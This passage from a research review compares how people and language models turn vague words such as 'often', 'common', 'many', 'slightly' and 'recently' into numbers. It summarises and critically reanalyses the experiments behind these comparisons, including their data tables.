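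Five days out of seven is 71%, so the two kinds of answer agree well. This is probably because the count stopped at "seven or more times", which encourages people to think of one occasion per day. For something that can happen ten times a day, the count and the share could lead to very different readings of "often".

The topic mattered more for "sometimes", which people placed 13 points higher on the slider for happiness than for loneliness. Peasgood and colleagues can't tell whether the negative wording or loneliness itself caused this difference. It could also be a base-rate effect, if people think loneliness is less common than happiness. The experiments in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* suggest that people take "frequently" to mean a smaller share when the event is rare.

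Stereotypes can have a similar effect. In *When "sometimes" means "often"* (2023), people inferred a higher frequency from the same adverb when the behaviour fitted a stereotype, and the effect was stronger for adverbs that denote high frequency. A stereotype may work like a base rate, since it leads the reader to expect the behaviour before reading the adverb.

### The numbers people give

In *Sometimes, often, and always*, Bocklisch, Bocklisch and Krems (2011) asked 85 students to think about the workload of their course and then give the typical, lowest and highest number of cases out of 100 for each of 11 German expressions. The table shows the typical values.

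| Expression | German original | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | nie | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| almost never | fast nie | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| rarely | selten | 18.5 | 6.4 |
| occasionally | gelegentlich | 28.9 | 12.2 |
| sometimes | manchmal | 33.1 | 11.0 |
| in half of the cases | in der Hälfte der Fälle | 50.1 | 1.2 |
| frequently | häufig | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| often | oft | 69.7 | 12.9 |
| most of the time | meistens | 75.5 | 9.1 |
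| almost always | fast immer | 88.1 | 9.5 |
| always | immer | 97.5 | 6.2 |

(Bocklisch and colleagues translate *selten* as "infrequently", but "rarely" is at least as common a translation.)

These numbers are close to those for probability words. "Often" is at 70 and "rarely" at 19, while the University of Illinois medians for "likely" and "unlikely" are 70 and 20. Mosteller and Youtz found that "often", "frequent", "likely" and "probable" had similar averages when combined with modifiers such as "very". In their English data, "always" averaged 98% and "never" 1%, almost the same as in the German data.

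The students' answers for "sometimes" varied no more than those for "often", even though "sometimes" strictly fits any share above zero, since a place that is always cold is also sometimes cold. Presumably the students assumed that anyone who meant "often" would have said so. "Possible" is just as broad in the strict sense, and it splits people into two groups.

The words are also unevenly spaced, with only the phrase for exactly half falling between "sometimes" and "frequently". This matters for questionnaires that score answers from 1 to 5, because the scoring treats the steps between answers as equal. One workplace questionnaire, the COPSOQ, offers "almost never", "infrequently", "sometimes", "often" and "always". By the students' numbers, the four steps between these answers are about 10, 15, 37 and 28 points.

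In the British survey, age, sex, education, health and first language explained at most 2.4% of the variance in people's slider readings of any frequency word. Adding the topic raised the figure for "sometimes" to 12%.

### "Common" side effects

On a side-effect label, a frequency word describes the share of patients affected, not how often the effect occurs in each patient. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a "common" side effect should affect 10 to 100 of every 1,000 patients, but the average reader expects almost 600. The overestimate is proportionally larger for rarer effects, with average estimates about 6 times the official maximum for "common", 18 times for "uncommon" and 100 times for "rare".

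People come much closer to the official scale when they start from the number. *Risk communication in clinical trials* describes a test in which patients chose one of the five official labels for frequencies from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20,000. For 1 in 40 (2.5%), 49% correctly chose "common". For the two lower frequencies below, the most popular label was one step too high. For 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and 29% the official "uncommon", and for 1 in 4,000, 34% chose "uncommon" and 24% the official "rare".

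Using "common" for 2.5% is inconsistent with taking it to mean 59%. One likely explanation is that the patients spread the five labels over the five frequencies they were shown, whereas a reader who sees only the word has no such range. A benchmark for frequency words therefore depends heavily on whether people convert words into numbers or numbers into words.

The four chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested exaggerated less than people do, but their average for "uncommon" was still almost 12 times the official maximum.

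Five of the ten words in the same experiment describe frequency ("rare", "uncommon", "common", "very common" and "usual") and five describe probability ("unlikely", "possible", "probable", "likely" and "very likely"). For each group, the table shows the average distance in percentage points between each chatbot's readings and the human averages.

| Model | Frequency words | Probability words |
|---|---|---|
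| ChatGPT-4o | 12.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
| Grok 2.0 | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.8 | 5.9 |

Every chatbot's answers were roughly twice as far from people's on the frequency words, or more. Much of the difference comes from "common" and "usual". The official definition of "common" may have lowered the chatbots' answers, since they have probably seen it in many package leaflets. "Usual" has no official definition, so something else must explain why the chatbots put it 23 to 60 points below the human average.

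All four chatbots also ranked "usual" below "very common", whereas people on average put "usual" at 75% and "very common" at 60%. The human order is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for "very common" runs from 42% to 78% and the averages for different words may come from different studies. Still, models rarely depart from the human order on probability words. All the questions were medical, so it is unclear whether the chatbots would match people any better on everyday topics.

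### GPT-4 on "never" and "sometimes"

Four of the 23 phrases in the coordination game by Maloney and colleagues express frequency: "never", "very rare", "almost never" and "sometimes". GPT-4 and people both gave percentages for them, but the article plots the percentages without printing their values. None of the four phrases was an outlier, so GPT-4's percentages for them can't have been wildly different from the median person's. The fitted lines don't add more detail about these four, because the other 19 phrases largely determine the lines.

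The game also didn't suit frequency words well. The smallest answer it allowed above zero was 5%, but "very rare" on the official side-effect scale means less than 0.01%, which is more than 500 times smaller. And if a doctor says that a drug "sometimes" causes headaches, a single percentage can't show whether the doctor means that some patients get them or that each patient gets them on some days.

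### Do older models know the order of the words?

Earlier research addressed a simpler question, whether models rank "often" as more frequent than "sometimes". It used models such as BERT (Google, 2018), which fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it.

*oLMpics* (2019) had such models complete statements like "rhinoceros … have fur" with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". Human annotators supplied the right answers. "Rarely" and "often" were right for almost a fifth of the training examples, but the models chose them less than 1% of the time. On one type of statement, a model always chose "sometimes". These failures could come from gaps in factual knowledge, such as whether rhinoceroses have fur, as well as from misinterpreting the frequency words.

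Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023), in *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, removed the need for facts by looking at the models' internal representations. A model represents each word in its context as a vector, a long list of numbers. They placed each adverb before the same 40 adjectives and measured how it changed the adjective's vector **v**. They then compared that change with the direction from the bottom word of the scale to the top one, here from "never" to "always":

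score = average of cos(**v**(adjective with adverb) − **v**(adjective alone), **v**(top) − **v**(bottom))

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite, so "often" should score higher than "sometimes". The next table gives the rank correlation between the order of the scores and the expected order for eight adverbs in each of three categories, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

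| Model | Frequency ("sometimes", "often") | Probability ("maybe", "certainly") | Degree ("slightly", "very") |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| BERT large | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa | −0.32 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Lorge and Pierrehumbert say that the models did worst on frequency words. That is true of the average over the three models, but only because of RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Both BERT models did worse on degree words than on frequency words.

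The result for BERT large is better than it looks. The expected order was the researchers' own, based on dictionary definitions, and ran "never", "occasionally", "sometimes", "often", "generally", "usually", "frequently", "always". The German students put "frequently" slightly below "often". If "frequently" moves there and the other words stay in place, the human order itself correlates with the expected one at only

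1 − 6 × (3² + 1² + 1² + 1²)/(8 × (8² − 1)) ≈ 0.86

However, the measure defines its scale by "never" and "always", which helps the model with those two words. The result also depends heavily on the method, since two alternatives gave BERT large a correlation of −0.07.

A second test checked whether the models could reason with the order. In "If it is often cold, then it is at least … cold", the gap should contain a weaker word such as "sometimes". Over all three categories, BERT large was correct only 35% of the time, mainly because it often filled the gap with "not". Ignoring negations raised this to 88%, but the researchers suspect that a preference for common words helped the models. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, chose negations less often on a sample of these sentences. It was correct 43% of the time, or 62% when negations were ignored, and tended to choose words from the top of the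 scale.

All of these models are far weaker than current ones, so their mistakes are poor evidence of how a chatbot interprets "often" today. Even if a model ranked the words perfectly, we still wouldn't know which numbers it attaches to them. For example, a model that put "sometimes" at 10% and "often" at 20% would have them in the right order.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have asked current models for percentages for a full set of frequency words and compared the answers with people's. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models 11 words, none of them about frequency. They asked for the probability that an event "WILL HAPPEN", which fits "likely" better than "often", because a bus that is often late may still be on time today. Asking on how many of 100 occasions the event happens would suit frequency words better and match the question the German students answered.

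A first comparison could use existing human data. *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 2006) archives a survey in which science writers gave percentages for 52 expressions. Researchers could ask current models for a percentage for each frequency word on that list, one word at a time. If models, like people, give "often" and "likely" nearly the same percentage, they should put "often" near 70%. A model that had learned the words mainly as evenly spaced questionnaire answers would instead put "sometimes" near 50%, well above the students' 33%.

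A fuller experiment would ask both people and models new questions, with separate ones for a share and a count. It would pair each word with a common event and a rare one, such as a late bus and a cancelled flight, and compare how far people's and models' readings of the word fall from the common event to the rare one. If answers varied as much as the students' did for "often", with a standard deviation of about 13 points, roughly 106 people per event would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two events.

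The experiment would also have to control which other words people see. In the British survey, the median count for "sometimes" in the happiness question was 4 when the list also contained "occasionally" and 3 when it contained "only occasionally". People usually rate a whole list of words at once, while researchers often give a model one word per query. Unless people and models get the words in the same way, a difference between their answers could come from the list instead of from the meaning of "sometimes".

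## How many is "a few", and how much is "slightly", to a model?

Language models usually rank "many" above "a few" and "extremely" above "slightly", but they often draw the boundaries of these words in different places than people do. Most experiments have tested which word a model matches to a known amount, not which number it gives for a word. The one experiment that made a model turn words such as "slightly" into numbers had no human participants.

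### What "many" and "few" depend on

Vague quantifiers are words for an amount with no exact boundary, such as "a few", "several" and "many". Like "often", "many" can refer to a share or to a count. If 30 of a ship's 600 passengers fall ill, the share is only 5%, but 30 sick people may still be many. Linguists write the two meanings of "many A are B" as

share: |A ∩ B| / |A| ≥ θ

count: |A ∩ B| ≥ *n*

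Here |A| is the number of passengers and |A ∩ B| is the number who are ill. An exact quantifier such as "more than half" has a fixed threshold, while θ and *n* for "many" depend on the context.

Expectation is a large part of that context. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, point out that 20 people at a conference would be unremarkable, but 20 toddlers there might well count as "many". They also cite experiments in which people's choice of quantifier depended on how large the objects were, how they were grouped and how many other objects were in the scene.

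A number alone can't express the difference in meaning between "few" and "a few", because both can describe the same number. "A few passengers fell ill" draws attention to the passengers who did, while "few passengers fell ill" draws attention to those who didn't. This contrast resembles polarity in probability words.

### Thresholds in text

Early work on models and quantifiers tested whether they could choose the right word rather than give a number. In *Some of Them Can be Guessed!* (2018), people and small neural networks guessed which quantifier was missing from a text. People guessed right 22.1% of the time when they saw one sentence and 25.8% when they saw three. The networks did better than people when they saw one sentence, but their accuracy fell when they saw three, apparently because they relied more on nearby words and grammar than on what the passage was about.

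A language model can turn some of these words into quantities without special training. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), a model translated sentences about objects in a scene into program code. It turned "only a few" into "3 or fewer", though the researchers had given it no examples of such phrases. The guess is sensible, but it sets an exact limit. The code accepts three objects, or even zero, and rejects four.

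In a larger text experiment, *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?* (2024) asked people and models questions such as whether many balls are yellow when 234 out of 500 are, with totals from 10 to 1,000. It measured the threshold for each quantifier, which is the share at which the majority answer changes from no to yes, or from yes to no for "few" and "less than half". Each of four groups of 100 English speakers answered about one quantifier, and the researchers excluded 38 of the 400 people for failing attention checks.

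People's threshold was 44.4% for "many" and 39.5% for "few". Out of 500 balls, they counted about 222 or more as "many" and about 198 or fewer as "few", so only a narrow range was neither. Their thresholds for "more than half" and "less than half" were 54.7% and 44.6% instead of 50%, because they had to estimate the shares without a calculator.

Fifteen models were asked the same questions. Twelve were open models, in six pairs of a base model trained only to predict text and a version further trained to follow instructions. The other three were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The table shows how far, on average, their thresholds were from people's, in percentage points.

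| Models | many | few | more than half | less than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six base models | 21.0 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 34.1 |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 16.1 | 10.4 | 30.9 | 20.9 |
| Three GPT models | 15.7 | 27.7 | 6.7 | 16.8 |

The paper's main conclusion is that models match people better on exact quantifiers than on vague ones, but the table supports this only for the GPT models. The other 12 models were further from people on the exact quantifiers than on the vague ones. The conclusion surprised the researchers, because a model that learns from how people use words should do well on words whose meaning depends on usage.

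The researchers also sorted the models by size and training, and report that only the small base models did not show the expected pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because if small and large instruction-tuned models had both been closer to people on exact quantifiers, their combined average would have been too. The conclusion is therefore safest for the three GPT models, all from 2024 or earlier.

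People's threshold for "many" stayed at roughly the same share of the balls whether there were 10 or 1,000, but in 11 of the 15 models it fell significantly as the total grew. For GPT-4 Turbo, it fell by at least 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the total (the exact figure depends on the base of the logarithm in the regression). The threshold possibly fell because these models partly use the count meaning. If "many" always required 100 yellow balls, the threshold would be 50% of 200 balls but only 10% of 1,000.

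For some models, the difference from people is less certain than these results suggest. The fitted line had a slope of −0.033 for people, which was not significantly different from zero, and −0.103 for GPT-4 Turbo. The slopes for GPT-4o (−0.052) and the base version of Mistral-7B (−0.042) were not far from people's.

### Rating quantifiers in photographs

Wong and colleagues tested quantifiers with photographs instead of stated numbers. They chose 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 objects of one kind, such as apples or birds, with the counts spread evenly. They wrote six statements about each photograph. Five used a quantifier ("few", "a few", "some", "many" or "a lot of"), as in "There are many apples in the image", and one had no quantifier. Each of 203 people used a slider to rate the accuracy of 100 statements, which gave 20,300 ratings, or about three per statement.

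The number of objects affected the ratings most. As it rose, people rated "many" and "a lot of" higher and "few" and "a few" lower. Ratings for "some" also fell, but less steeply. The share of the image that the objects covered and their usual size in real life had weaker effects. People were somewhat readier to accept "many" for large things than for small ones, so it may take fewer buses than berries for people to accept the word.

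As the count rose, ratings for "few" and "a few" fell at almost the same rate, with slopes of −0.37 and −0.38 in the statistical model. This fits the idea that the two differ mainly in polarity rather than number. Even after allowing for differences between people, the statistical model explained only about half of the variation in the ratings.

Wong and colleagues then tested five open vision-and-language models, which take both an image and text as input, by three methods:

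- For production, they asked how the model would describe the amount of apples and measured how probable it found each statement as an answer.
- For rating, they asked it to score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 100.
- For multiple choice, they listed all six statements and measured how probable it found each option's letter.

The next table shows how closely the measures agree on which images suit a word best. Each figure is a correlation averaged over the five quantifiers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

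| Model | Production and people | Multiple choice and people | Production and multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Molmo | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.13 |

The fifth model, BLIP-2, scored −0.03 on production, and Wong and colleagues left it out of the multiple-choice results because it had not been trained to follow instructions. Even for LLaVA-OneVision, the results from the two methods agreed with each other slightly less than either agreed with people's. Molmo's results look unrelated to people's on production and moderately similar on multiple choice, so a study using only one method could have reached either conclusion.

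Results differed again with the rating method. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP mostly failed to answer with a number, and the other three models nearly always chose scores near 0 or 100, as if each statement were either right or wrong. They rarely accepted "few", while the two LLaVA models accepted "some" however many objects there were. Wong and colleagues suggest that these models took "There are some apples" to mean only that apples were present. That is the strict meaning of "some", but people rated it lower as the number of objects rose.

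Wong and colleagues conclude that judging a quantifier and producing one may rely on different processes in these models. The two LLaVA models resembled people in producing quantifiers when the question asked about the amount, but not when it asked for a description of the image. With only about three ratings per statement, the benchmark is noisy, which probably lowers all the correlations with people.

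### Seeing the amount and naming it

A model that calls 80 apples "a few" may misunderstand the phrase or may have miscounted the apples. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models and human linguistic cognition* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) separated these errors by showing 240 people and five models images of 100 squares and circles. For each image, it asked whether "a few", "some", "many" or "most" of the objects were squares, and roughly what percentage were. The experiment ran in six languages, with 40 people in each.

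The two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, estimated the percentages well. The three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2, tended to report too few squares when squares were in the majority.

In most of the languages, people used "a few", "some", "many" and "most" for progressively larger amounts. Catalan was an exception, because some speakers used *uns quants* ("a few") for smaller amounts than *alguns* ("some") and others did the reverse. The reasoning models mostly followed the usual order, though GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many". The general-purpose models mostly didn't follow it, and GPT-4o used "most" in some cases where its own estimate was below half.

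The reasoning models still differed from people on where the words apply. People's use of "most" peaked at 91–100% in every language, while the two models' use peaked between 51% and 70%. In one comparison, the middle half of people's uses of "many" ran from 40% to 80%, while the models' ran from 30% to 50%. The models therefore seem to switch from "many" to "most" at about half, where "most" becomes literally true, while people often keep using "many" well beyond that point.

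The general-purpose models' results for "most" partly reflect poor estimates of percentages. Montero and colleagues sorted each use of a word by the percentage the model had reported, so a model that seldom reports more than 90% can't use "most" mainly for 91–100%. Their result for "many" is also hard to compare with VAQUUM's, because people in that study judged counts in photographs without being told the total.

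### Ten words from "slightly" to "drastically"

Words such as "slightly" and "substantially" express the degree of a quality or change. A user who asks an AI agent to "slightly increase" a budget leaves the amount to the model. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured which amounts Claude Haiku 4.5 chose. The model controlled how an imaginary team of architects divided 100% of its time among three tasks, and had to set a new percentage for one of them, innovation.

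In the first condition, the prompt asked the architects to spend "slightly more time" on innovation, or used one of nine other words, without stating the current share. Tabach ran each prompt 30 times. In the second, the prompt gave a current share, which took ten values from 0% to 89%. With ten control runs that requested exact numbers, this makes

300 + 3,000 + 10 = 3,310

runs. He carried out the full set at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, for a total of 6,620.

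At temperature 0 and with no current share given, the ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%. "Moderately" gave 45%, lower than "slightly", perhaps because the word can also suggest restraint. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" fell between 60% and 70%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%. Raising the temperature spread the answers out a little but did not clearly separate the weaker words.

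This condition can't show how large a change "slightly" means to the model, because "slightly more" has no definite answer without a starting point. For example, 50% is slightly more than 45% but much more than 10%. Tabach suggests that 50% is a non-committal choice, but he didn't test a prompt that asked for more innovation without a degree word, and the model might have answered 50% to that too.

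When the prompt did state the current share, Tabach found that it explained 78.2% of the variation in the new share, compared with 7.9% for the word. He concludes that the state dominates the word. Much of this result is arithmetic, however, because the new share is the old share plus the change. Suppose the ten words always added 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 points, so that each meant exactly the same everywhere. Over Tabach's nine starting shares from 0% to 75%, the variance of the starting shares is 561 and the variance of the changes is 33. The starting share would then explain

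561/(561 + 33) ≈ 94%

of the variance in the new share. His percentages are based on ranks, so they aren't directly comparable, but a large effect of the starting share doesn't show that the words' meanings changed.

The size of the changes is better evidence. When the starting share was 0% or 5%, the five stronger words led to shares about 40 points higher than the five weaker ones. The gap was 5 points when the start was 50%, and there was no gap at 75% because all ten words led to 80%.

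Some narrowing of the gap between the words is reasonable, since a share of 75% can rise by only 25 points. A word might stand for a fraction of the remaining room, much as "very" halves the distance to the end of the scale in Mosteller and Youtz's rule for probability words. But the model's gap shrank faster than the room did. If it had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about 20 points at 50% and 10 points at 75%.

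When the share started at 89%, the model sometimes left it unchanged. At temperature 0, it did so in all 30 runs with "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", usually with a note that the shares had to add up to 100%. With the weaker words, it always made a small increase. "Dramatically" and "drastically" had both produced 70% in the first condition, but here the model made no change in 29 of 30 runs with "dramatically" and only 2 of 30 with "drastically", which it seems to have interpreted as "as much as possible".

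People might do much the same, but Tabach only plans a survey and has no human data for this task. We therefore can't tell whether people also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as equal or would make the same distinctions near the limit. Tabach cites a 1959 study by Norman Cliff in which adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" each multiplied an adjective's strength by a stable amount, but those participants rated descriptions and didn't set shares. The experiment also covers only one small model and doesn't test decreases.

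### When is a plant "slightly tall"?

People and models judged the same degree words in *MASP* (Gao, Ding and Liu, 2025). The questions state, for example, that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then ask whether a plant of some other height is "very tall" or "slightly tall". Each item used 40 heights and either one of six degree words or no degree word. Eleven models judged whether each statement followed. People instead gave the lowest and highest heights that fitted each phrase, 80 of them in Chinese and 40 in English.

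Words that strengthen the adjective, such as "very" and "extremely", raised the height at which both people and models accepted the description. People accepted phrases with a weakening word, such as "slightly tall", most often for plants of middling height, around 110 cm in one example, and less often for taller ones. The models, however, accepted these phrases more readily the taller the plant was.

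The table gives correlations with people's judgments on the Chinese questions for four of the models. Each of the last two columns gives averages over three words.

| Model | No degree word | Strengthening words | Weakening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

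In the English results, the printed correlation for "somewhat" is identical to the one for the adjective alone for all 11 models, which is almost certainly a copying error. For "slightly", GPT-4o scored 0.70 and Gemini 0.80, so the English results suggest the same conclusion.

The difference in question format may explain part of the gap. A person who fills in "between __ and __ cm" has to choose an upper limit, whereas a model that judges whether a statement follows can reason that a very tall plant is at least slightly tall, just as a person who ate all the biscuits also ate some of them. The LLaVA models' acceptance of "some" at any count fits the same literal interpretation. But people had answered nearly the same question about "some" and their ratings fell, so the format isn't always the cause.

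To compare the patterns in more detail, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of positive answers at each height *x*:

*f*(*x*) = *A*/(1 + *e*^(*B*(*x* − *C*))) + *a* · *e*^(−(*x* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²))

The first part is an S-shaped step of height *A* centred on *C*. It suits "very tall", since every plant above some height qualifies. The second is a bump around *μ*, which suits "slightly tall" because that fits only a limited range of heights. As the degree words got stronger, people's threshold *C* jumped within one or two neighbouring words, while the models' threshold rose more gradually. People's *A* also generally grew with stronger words. The models' *A* was highest for the adjective alone, so adding any degree word seems to have made them less likely to accept a statement.

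Gao and colleagues also tested negation. "Not very tall" covers every height that isn't very tall, while "very not tall", an unusual phrase in English, strengthens "not tall". They compared the models' answers with a theoretical curve because they collected no human answers for these phrases. They write in their abstract that models fail to understand the negated forms, but in their results section that the models distinguish the two forms correctly. So the experiment doesn't settle how well models match people on negated degree words.

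### "Long-distance" migration

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the quantity. Outside the laboratory, readers often have to infer it from a text before they can decide whether a word applies. In *Conceptual Vagueness in Human and LLM Representations*, Wang, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to classify migration articles as being about long-distance or short-distance moves. Most of the articles used neither label.

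Even informed readers agreed only moderately, and the models' answers varied to a similar degree, with no stable boundary. Readers disagreed partly because some missed indirect clues about distance, and partly because they interpreted those clues differently. People and models may have disagreed about different articles, even though their answers varied by a similar amount. The answers were categories rather than distances, so they can't show how many kilometres "long-distance" means to people or models.

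## How long is "soon" or "recently" to a model?

In published experiments, no one seems to have asked both people and language models how many hours or days "soon" or "recently" means. The closest test, from 2025, had four older models answer questions about past events that contained "recently" or one of three similar phrases. The models did worse on these than on questions with dates, although the scoring exaggerates the difference. More evidence exists on how people use such words, at least words about the past.

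### Teeth, birthdays and weddings

The span of time a word like "just" covers depends on the event. Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985), in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, give the examples "John has just smoked a cigaret" and "John has just married". John probably smoked the cigarette minutes ago, but he could have married last week. They traced the difference to how long each event lasts and how often it happens. The meaning of frequency words such as "often" also depends on the event.

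In *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) used data from their 2024 online survey. Adult native English speakers read how long ago something had happened and rated how well a time word described it. In one item, they read that Tom's birthday was one day ago and rated the sentence "Tom had his birthday recently".

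The survey covered six events: brushing teeth, a birthday, a vacation, a sabbatical, a year abroad and a marriage. It combined each with "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago" at seven distances in time. A separate questionnaire for each event went to 100 people, which gave

6 × 4 × 7 × 100 = 16,800

ratings. The researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. For one event and one word, the average ratings trace a membership function like the one for "likely", but over time instead of percentages.

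### A fixed meaning and a stretchable scale

Kenneweg and colleagues' model assumes that "recently" has one meaning for all events, and that each event only stretches or shrinks the time scale. They call it factorized because it separates the word from the event. The first step turns the elapsed time *t* into a number *x*:

*x* = ½ (1 + erf(*t*/(√2 σₑ)))

Here erf is the error function, so *x* is the share of a bell curve that lies below *t*. The curve is centred on zero and has standard deviation σₑ. For something happening right now, *x* is 0.5, and for something in the distant past it is nearly 1. Only σₑ depends on the event. Its fitted value is 935 minutes (about 16 hours) for brushing teeth and 2,334,869 minutes (about 4.4 years) for a marriage.

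The second step calculates how well the word fits:

fit = exp(−½ ((*x* − μₐ)/σₐ)²)

The values μₐ and σₐ belong to the word. For "recently" they are 0.45 and 0.09, whatever the event.

Suppose Tom's birthday was a month ago, or 43,800 minutes. The fitted σₑ for a birthday is 314,830 minutes, so

*x* = ½ (1 + erf(43,800/(√2 × 314,830))) ≈ 0.5553

fit = exp(−½ ((0.5553 − 0.45)/0.09)²) ≈ 0.50

"Recently" is therefore a borderline description of when Tom had his birthday. The word's fit is 0.82 if he got married a month ago and practically zero if he last brushed his teeth a month ago.

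The same calculation gives the point at which each word's fit crosses 0.5. The times in the table are approximate because the published values for the words have only two decimal places.

| Event | "Just" falls below 0.5 after | "Recently" falls below 0.5 after | "Long time ago" rises above 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Birthday | 15 days | 31 days | 133 days |
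| Vacation | 19 days | 39 days | 168 days |
| Sabbatical | 38 days | 78 days | 338 days |
| Year abroad | 59 days | 121 days | 526 days |
| Marriage | 110 days | 228 days | 990 days |

"Recently" lasts about twice as long as "just" for every event, but this follows from the assumption that changing the event only stretches the time scale. The differences between events come from the ratings, and they don't follow a simple rule based on frequency. "Recently" ends after about a twelfth of the time between birthdays, but after almost a fifth of the time between tooth brushings for someone who brushes twice a day. Kenneweg and colleagues think that frequency and duration probably determine σₑ together, but haven't worked out how.

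Kenneweg and colleagues compared their factorized model with a conceptually simpler one that fits a separate bell curve over time to each of the 24 pairs of event and word. Each curve has its own centre and width, so the simpler model has 48 parameters. The factorized model has 14, one for each event and two for each word. Both had an average error of 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1, so Kenneweg and colleagues prefer the factorized model because it has fewer parameters. Its advantage grows with the vocabulary, since 16 events and 16 words would require 32 fitted functions instead of 256.

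The error of 0.20 is measured against individual ratings rather than their average, so it can be large because people disagree. If half the people rate a statement 0.3 and the other half 0.7, even the best single prediction is off by 0.2 on average. Both models had their largest error on "some time ago" (0.28 and 0.29), which suggests that people disagree most about that phrase.

The comparison doesn't show how well the model would predict a new event, because the researchers calculated the errors on the ratings they had used to fit it. A stricter test would fit the four words on five events, use a few of the sixth event's ratings to estimate its σₑ, and predict the rest of its ratings.

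### TRAVELER

The same researchers tested language models on these words in *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3,300 questions. They gave each model the current date and time and a list of 5 to 100 invented household events, such as Tom eating risotto in the kitchen on a certain afternoon, then asked it a question about the list. A third of the questions were explicit, naming a date, month or year. Another third were implicit, using references such as "yesterday" and "last month" that depend on the current date. The rest used the four vague expressions from the earlier survey.

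A vague question has no single right answer, so the researchers ran seven new surveys, one for each type of event, with 50 native speakers each. They took the median rating as the probability that a word fits an event at a given distance. Suppose Tom ate risotto in the kitchen two hours ago and also a week ago, and the question is whether he ate it there "a long time ago". The probability is 0 for the first meal and 0.75 for the second, so the probability that the phrase fits at least one of them is

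1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75

A model that answers yes earns 0.75 points, and one that answers no earns 0.25.

The table shows the average accuracy in percent over all list lengths, at temperature zero.

| Model | Explicit | Implicit | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (7B) | 84 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 75 | 58 | 45 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 92 | 74 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 64 | 42 |
| Average | 84 | 58 | 39 |

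All four models did worst on the vague questions. (The 45% appears as the smaller Llama model's score in the table and the discussion, but as the larger one's in another passage.) Kenneweg and colleagues conclude that language models have a specific difficulty with vague expressions.

The scores for the three types of question aren't directly comparable, though. A perfect model would score 100% on the explicit questions, but the best possible answer about Tom's risotto earns only 75%. The paper doesn't report the highest possible score on the vague questions, or what a person would score. All four models scored below 50% on the vague questions, but this doesn't show that they did worse than chance. Tossing a coin would earn 50% on any yes-or-no question, however people had rated the word, but the vague questions also asked who did something and how often, which is much harder to guess. The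 paper doesn't report the vague yes-or-no results separately.

Some of the errors probably have nothing to do with the meaning of the words. GPT-4's accuracy on vague questions was 34 points lower with 100 events than with five, although a longer list doesn't change what "recently" means. The prompt may also have lowered accuracy. The researchers chose it for its results on explicit and implicit questions, and it included an instruction to check whether each event's date matched the question, but "recently" doesn't specify a date to match.

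The human ratings also cover only the last two days for "just" and "recently" and the last week for the other two phrases, while the invented events cover almost nine months. If the events' dates are spread evenly, fewer than one event in 100 falls within the last two days. Kenneweg and colleagues don't explain how they scored older events.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current models would do. The results also can't show whether a model takes "recently" to mean a longer or shorter time than people do.

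### Choosing events or stating a number

Asking a model which events fit "recently" gives less information about how it interprets the word than asking it for a number of days. If a model accepts a risotto eaten 5 hours ago as recent and rejects one eaten 40 hours ago, its limit could be 10 hours or 30, and its score would be the same. Asking about the same meal at many time gaps would locate the limit, similar to how researchers found the share of yellow balls at which models switch to "many". TRAVELER could support this analysis, but the published scores combine all time gaps and all four expressions.

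Asking for a number gives a word's limit directly but doesn't show how gradually the word stops fitting. People's ratings of how well "recently" fits fall slowly as time passes, so turning them into one number requires a cut-off. In the factorized model, "recently" stops applying to a birthday after about 6 days with a cut-off of 0.8, 31 days with 0.5 and 62 days with 0.2.

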